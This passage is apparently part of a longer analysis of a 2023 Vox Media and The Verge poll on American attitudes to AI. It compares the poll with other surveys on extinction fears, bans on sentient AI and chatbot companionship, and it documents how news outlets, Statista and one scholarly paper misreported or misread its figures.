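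The second reading explains more of the evidence. People can want someone to guard against a danger they seldom think about. But the exact percentages are not very reliable, and 38 percent is a poor estimate of how many Americans expected AI to destroy civilization in their lifetimes. Rethink Priorities' figure of 22 percent, for the next 50 years, is a better estimate.

More recent polls show no clear growth in fears of extinction, though few of them repeat a question from an earlier poll. In August 2025, 16 percent of respondents to a YouGov poll put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war. The Decoder reported that a rogue AI destroying civilization was the least common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 27 percent.

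Reuters and Ipsos did repeat some questions. In both May 2023 and August 2025, 67 percent expected AI to have unpredictable consequences beyond human control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) and earlier results listed by AI Impacts. The share calling AI bad for humanity fell from 52 percent to the 47 percent reported by Futurism. But Konduparty notes that 73 percent were concerned about the growing use of AI by June 2026, up from 68 percent in 2023. Everyday worries such as jobs and misinformation could explain that increase.

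### Would people accept sentient AI?

Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that AI will become sentient at some point, and 36 percent agreed that companies should not be allowed to produce a "conscious" or "sentient" AI. The Verge concluded from the second figure that "most people won't stand in the way", but this counts everyone without an opinion as accepting such AI.

In the AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked adults directly whether they supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. In the main survey of 1,169 adults, which ran in April and May 2023 and overlapped with the Vox Media poll, 61.5 percent supported a ban. In a supplementary survey of 1,099 adults between May and July, 69.5 percent did. Support had been 57.7 percent in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

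Part of the gap between 36 and 61.5 percent comes from the answer options. The agree-or-disagree questions in AIMS had three levels of agreement, three of disagreement and a separate "no opinion" option, with no neutral midpoint. People who only "somewhat" agreed therefore counted as supporters, whereas Vox Media's figure probably includes only the two answers showing the strongest agreement on its scale. The AIMS researchers also defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Respondents who have just read about suffering may be more willing to support a ban than those who have to guess what "sentient" means.

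The AIMS result also has weaknesses. AIMS recruited from commercial survey panels, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements could have raised support there too. All five proposed bans won majorities, including bans on robot-human hybrids and smarter-than-human AI, so some respondents may have been expressing general unease. Even so, the survey undermines The Verge's inference. About a third of The Verge's respondents and about three-fifths of AIMS's agreed with a prohibition, and neither result shows that most Americans were happy for companies to go ahead.

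The share of people who expected sentient AI, 51 percent, depends just as much on the answer options. When the AIMS researchers asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure. In the same survey, they asked how many years it would take, without a "not sure" option. Only 10 percent said it would never happen, and 20 percent said it already had. Many people evidently had no settled view and gave an estimate because the question required one.

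### Emotional relationships with AI

Fifty-six percent of respondents to the Vox Media poll thought people would develop emotional relationships with AI, and 35 percent were open to one themselves if they were lonely. The prediction has come true, though it was easy to fulfil because it did not specify how many people would form such relationships.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reports that 27 percent of US adults who use the internet have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI chatbots. The figure comes from a May 2026 YouGov survey, which Rainie and Husser (2026) describe in *The Rise of AI Companions*. YouGov screened about 4,000 adults and asked detailed questions of the 1,000 who used chatbots for emotional or social purposes.

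The definition of these "companion users" is broad, and 45 percent of them described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. Multiplying their answers by 27 percent gives a better idea of how common closer attachments are.

| Answer | Share of companion users | Approximate share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone | 38% | 10% |
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one chatbot | 36% | 10% |
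| AI has become somewhat like a friend or confidante | 17% | 5% |
| Have used AI for romantic chat in the past six months | 9% | 2% |

About one online adult in ten feels an emotional connection to a chatbot. That is well below the 35 percent who were open to a relationship in 2023, but those respondents were imagining themselves lonely, and many may not have been lonely since. Companion use was more common among younger people in Elon's survey, at 36 percent of adults under 30 compared with 14 percent of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026) gives a lower figure for young adults, but on the narrower question of emotional support.

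## How were the results reported and cited?

Vox Media's press release and The Verge's article both appeared on 26 June 2023, but they described the public's mood differently. Vox Media called Americans "cautiously optimistic" in a subheading and gave no supporting figure. The release highlighted how many people had used AI, how often it came up in conversation, how many wanted AI content labelled, and how many expected disruption at work or big changes in society. The release left out how many people felt anxious or excited, and the 38 percent who agreed that AI will wipe out human civilization. The Verge reported these figures and saw a slight lean towards pessimism.

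The release also contains a few claims that are not in The Verge's article. Edwin Wong, one of the two credited study authors, said that two-thirds of Americans had a strong interest in AI, and that most people expected AI to have the largest impact of any new technology, "at parity with breakthroughs in solar power and electric vehicles". The second claim contradicts itself, since the largest impact cannot also be an equal one. The Verge's chart puts AI 5 points ahead of electric vehicles and does not cover solar power.

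Vox Media was also less careful than The Verge in describing the tools people had used. The Verge wrote that one in three people had tried an "AI-powered" tool and warned that the definition was fuzzy. In its release, Vox Media called these "generative artificial intelligence tools" and gave no such warning.

Vox Media kept the upbeat tone when it published the survey's second wave in 2024. It said that, "for all the discussion about AI replacing things", the technology was really about augmentation. None of the takeaways it listed concerned extinction or sentience.

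### Coverage in 2023

The survey attracted little coverage. The most prominent article seems to be *Most US Adults Think AI Does Better Work Than They Do* in TheWrap, an entertainment trade publication. Major newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies do not seem to have covered the survey, although online searches can miss old articles.

Most of the other coverage came from specialist websites and newsletters, which tended to pick findings that would interest their readers. OnMSFT, a Microsoft news site, put AI use in its headline, *One in three Americans have tried generative AI tools, new survey shows* (2023), and adopted the press release's word "generative". HealthExec's *Anxiety edging out excitement over our AI-everywhere future*, written for health-care managers, led with the public's mood. NAB Amplify, a website of the National Association of Broadcasters, concentrated on creative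 uses and copyright. The Donut's newsletter reported three findings, on AI use, expected impact and sentience.

Some pieces were little more than summaries. Geek News Central's *public opinion on ai concerns* (2023) is a single paragraph in a podcast's show notes. The marketing newsletter Domorewith.ai condensed the whole article, often in The Verge's own words. OODA Loop, a site about security and technology, reprinted The Verge's introduction and added one sentence on awareness and use. Analytics Vidhya, a data science site, took all its survey figures from the press release.

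The articles by OnMSFT and Geek News Central are dated 26 June, and The Donut's is dated 27 June. NAB Amplify gives no date for its article, but it advertises a trade show in late October, so the article probably appeared by the autumn of 2023.

None of these nine outlets repeated the phrase "cautiously optimistic". Those that described the overall mood said, as The Verge had, that it leaned towards worry. HealthExec gave the fullest account. It included the complete breakdown of anxious and excited answers, and The Verge's warnings that "AI tool" is a fuzzy term and that some popular rules would be hard to enforce.

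In the survey, 43 percent agreed that companies should prevent AI from making derivative work. Geek News Central and NAB Amplify followed The Verge in counting everyone else as opposed, and reported that most people did not want limits. TheWrap instead presented the figure as a sign that many people may care about defending human artists. That reading is safer because it doesn't require assuming that everyone else was opposed.

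Some outlets introduced errors of their own. NAB Amplify wrote that people expected threats to "privacy and government", misreading a sentence in which The Verge listed threats to privacy separately from misuse by governments and companies. OODA Loop described Gen Z as "dominating" AI use, although The Verge's chart shows slightly more Millennial users.

| Outlet | Main subject | On the 38% who agreed AI will wipe out civilization | On the 36% who agreed with barring sentient AI |
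|---|---|---|---|
| TheWrap | AI's work compared with people's own | Not mentioned | 64% "weren't opposed" to it |
| NAB Amplify | Creative uses and copyright | "Nearly 40%" think it will | Two-thirds "don't have an issue" |
| HealthExec | Anxiety and excitement | 38% are "disquieted" by the potential | 64% "don't mind" |
| OnMSFT | AI use | "Almost 38 percent worry" about a threat | Not mentioned |
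| The Donut | Use, impact and sentience | Not mentioned | 64% "expressed no concerns" |
| Domorewith.ai | Summary of the article | Not mentioned | 64% "are not opposed" |
| Geek News Central | Artists, regulation and mood | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Analytics Vidhya | Summary of the press release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OODA Loop | Awareness and use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

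### The extinction figure

Only three of the nine outlets mentioned the 38 percent, and none put it in a headline. Reuters, by contrast, put the 61 percent from its own poll with Ipsos in a headline in May. Vox Media left the 38 percent out of its press release, which may be part of the reason, since an outlet that worked only from the release would not have seen it. The figure was also easy to miss in The Verge's article, where it appears late in the text and in none of the tables.

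Respondents had agreed that AI *will* wipe out human civilization. Of the three outlets, only NAB Amplify kept this meaning, though it rounded the figure up. The other two reported a worry instead of a prediction. OnMSFT wrote that respondents worried AI "poses a threat", and HealthExec wrote that AI's potential to wipe out human civilization made them uneasy.

This makes the finding sound less extreme, but it also presents the number as the answer to a question that wasn't in the survey. A question about worry might well have produced a higher figure, as YouGov's question about concern did that spring.

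The Verge had also speculated that the 38 percent who expected AI to end civilization might explain why more people were worried than not. NAB Amplify repeated this almost word for word, while HealthExec treated it as a quip. The Verge published nothing to test the idea, such as a comparison of anxiety between people who expected this outcome and those who didn't.

### TheWrap's "Most US Adults"

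TheWrap opened its article by reporting that most American adults believe AI produces better work than they do. However, only people who had used AI for a given kind of work rated its results. About one in eighteen adults had used AI for artwork and preferred its result.

The Verge's wording made the mistake easy to make. Its heading was "Most people thought AI did a better job than they could have", and the table underneath did not state whose answers it showed. However, the text just above refers to "people who used AI", and The Verge had already reported that only one in three people had tried such a tool. TheWrap replaced "most people", which could mean most of those asked, with "most US adults", which is wrong. It also left out the one-in-three figure, the one fact that might have made its readers doubt the claim.

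A line under the headline makes a stronger claim, that over 60 percent of respondents feel AI "produces superior artwork". Readers don't learn until later in the article what the artwork is superior to. The survey compared the AI's work only with what the user could have made, and in the second wave most people did not think AI did better work than professionals.

TheWrap then drew on the supposed majority and found it significant that almost half of respondents wanted to protect artists "despite" believing that AI improved their own work. It suggested that many of them might not understand how generative AI works. But someone can be pleased with a picture made by AI and still think that companies should stop AI from copying artists. The Verge also did not report how many people held both views, so the two groups may not overlap much.

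TheWrap's article identifies which kinds of work received some of the ratings. Artwork had the highest score, 61 percent, as The Verge's text had implied, and essay writing had the lowest, 45 percent.

### The 64 percent with no objection to sentient AI

Five of the nine outlets wrongly reported that about two-thirds of people accepted the development of sentient AI. More outlets made this error than mentioned extinction. The Verge itself made the error by counting everyone except the 36 percent who favoured a prohibition among the "close to two-thirds" who had no issue with such AI.

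TheWrap, The Donut, HealthExec and Domorewith.ai made the error look more like an answer people gave by printing an exact 64 percent. The Verge's text has only the approximate phrase, and its table has only the 36 percent. TheWrap wrote that 64 percent of respondents "said they weren't opposed". As far as the published tables show, respondents didn't say this, because the statement they rated was about a prohibition.

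The Donut's claim that 64 percent "expressed no concerns" is the furthest from the evidence, because a person could worry a great deal about sentient AI and still not want the government to ban it. The Donut also described the AI as "human-like", a term not used in the survey statement. Readers of any of these articles would probably not expect that 69 percent of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI in another 2023 survey, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which presents results from the AIMS project.

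### Statista's "copying"

Statista wrote that 44 percent of respondents "used AI to copy someone's artwork". The survey statement was about telling an AI to create something in "the style or voice of a writer, artist, or well known figure". Someone who asked ChatGPT for a birthday poem in the voice of a famous actor could agree with that statement without copying anything or using any images.

The survey's other results show that Statista's version can't be right. Only 27 percent of AI users had made artwork with AI. If the 44 percent is also a share of AI users, at least 17 percent of AI users had imitated somebody without ever making artwork with AI. If it is a share of all adults, as Statista assumed, the mismatch is far larger, because only about 9 percent of adults had made artwork with AI.

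The difference between a style and a work matters in the dispute over AI art because US copyright protects particular works but generally not styles. Statista's wording therefore suggests that nearly half of the respondents did something that might be unlawful.

The Verge was again the first to shorten the result. Its heading was "A lot of people have copied an artist", though the table below gave the full statement. Statista kept "copied" and narrowed "artist" to "artwork". NAB Amplify also narrowed the result to art, describing people "generating art" in the style or voice of others, but it kept the references to writers and well-known figures.

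Statista's version may also last longer than a news article. The entry provides ready-made citations in several academic formats, most of which name The Verge as the author of the chart. A student who copies the sentence about artwork and pastes in one of those citations will attribute Statista's words to The Verge.

### Use in research

At least one scholarly work has cited the survey. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) examine what could go wrong if society forms false beliefs about whether AI is conscious. To show what the public thinks now, they cite The Verge's finding that around half of Americans expect a sentient AI at some point, alongside the AIMS finding that nearly 40 percent thought sentient AI was possible.

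Fernandez and colleagues introduce the AIMS result with the word "similarly", but the share who think sentient AI is possible is smaller than the share who expect it. It should be larger, because anyone who expects sentient AI should also think it possible. The "not sure" option in AIMS probably explains much of the difference. The paper also carefully defines sentience as the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain, which The Verge's poll did not do. Fernandez and colleagues caution that the available surveys focus on the United States and Britain.

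Fernandez and colleagues cite the poll a second time when they consider how beliefs might change. Some users of companion apps such as Replika have come to believe that their AI partners are sentient, and Fernandez and colleagues suggest that such relationships may become more common and spread that belief. As evidence, they cite the 56 percent of respondents who expected people to form emotional relationships with AI and the 35 percent who were open to one if lonely. These figures support the claim that such relationships may become more common, but they are not evidence that the relationships would spread belief in AI sentience, because The Verge did not report whether people open to a relationship were also more likely to expect sentient AI.

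Fernandez and colleagues cite the AIMS survey, in which 61.5 percent of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, to show that the American public shares their view that nobody should build conscious AI on purpose. The Verge drew nearly the opposite conclusion about public opinion from its own poll in the same year.

AI Impacts, a research group, does not include the poll in its list of US opinion surveys. The list, last updated in January 2024, covers 45 surveys that AI Impacts considers high-quality, including thirteen dated between April and June 2023. It has results on extinction from YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos and Rethink Priorities, but not The Verge's 38 percent figure.
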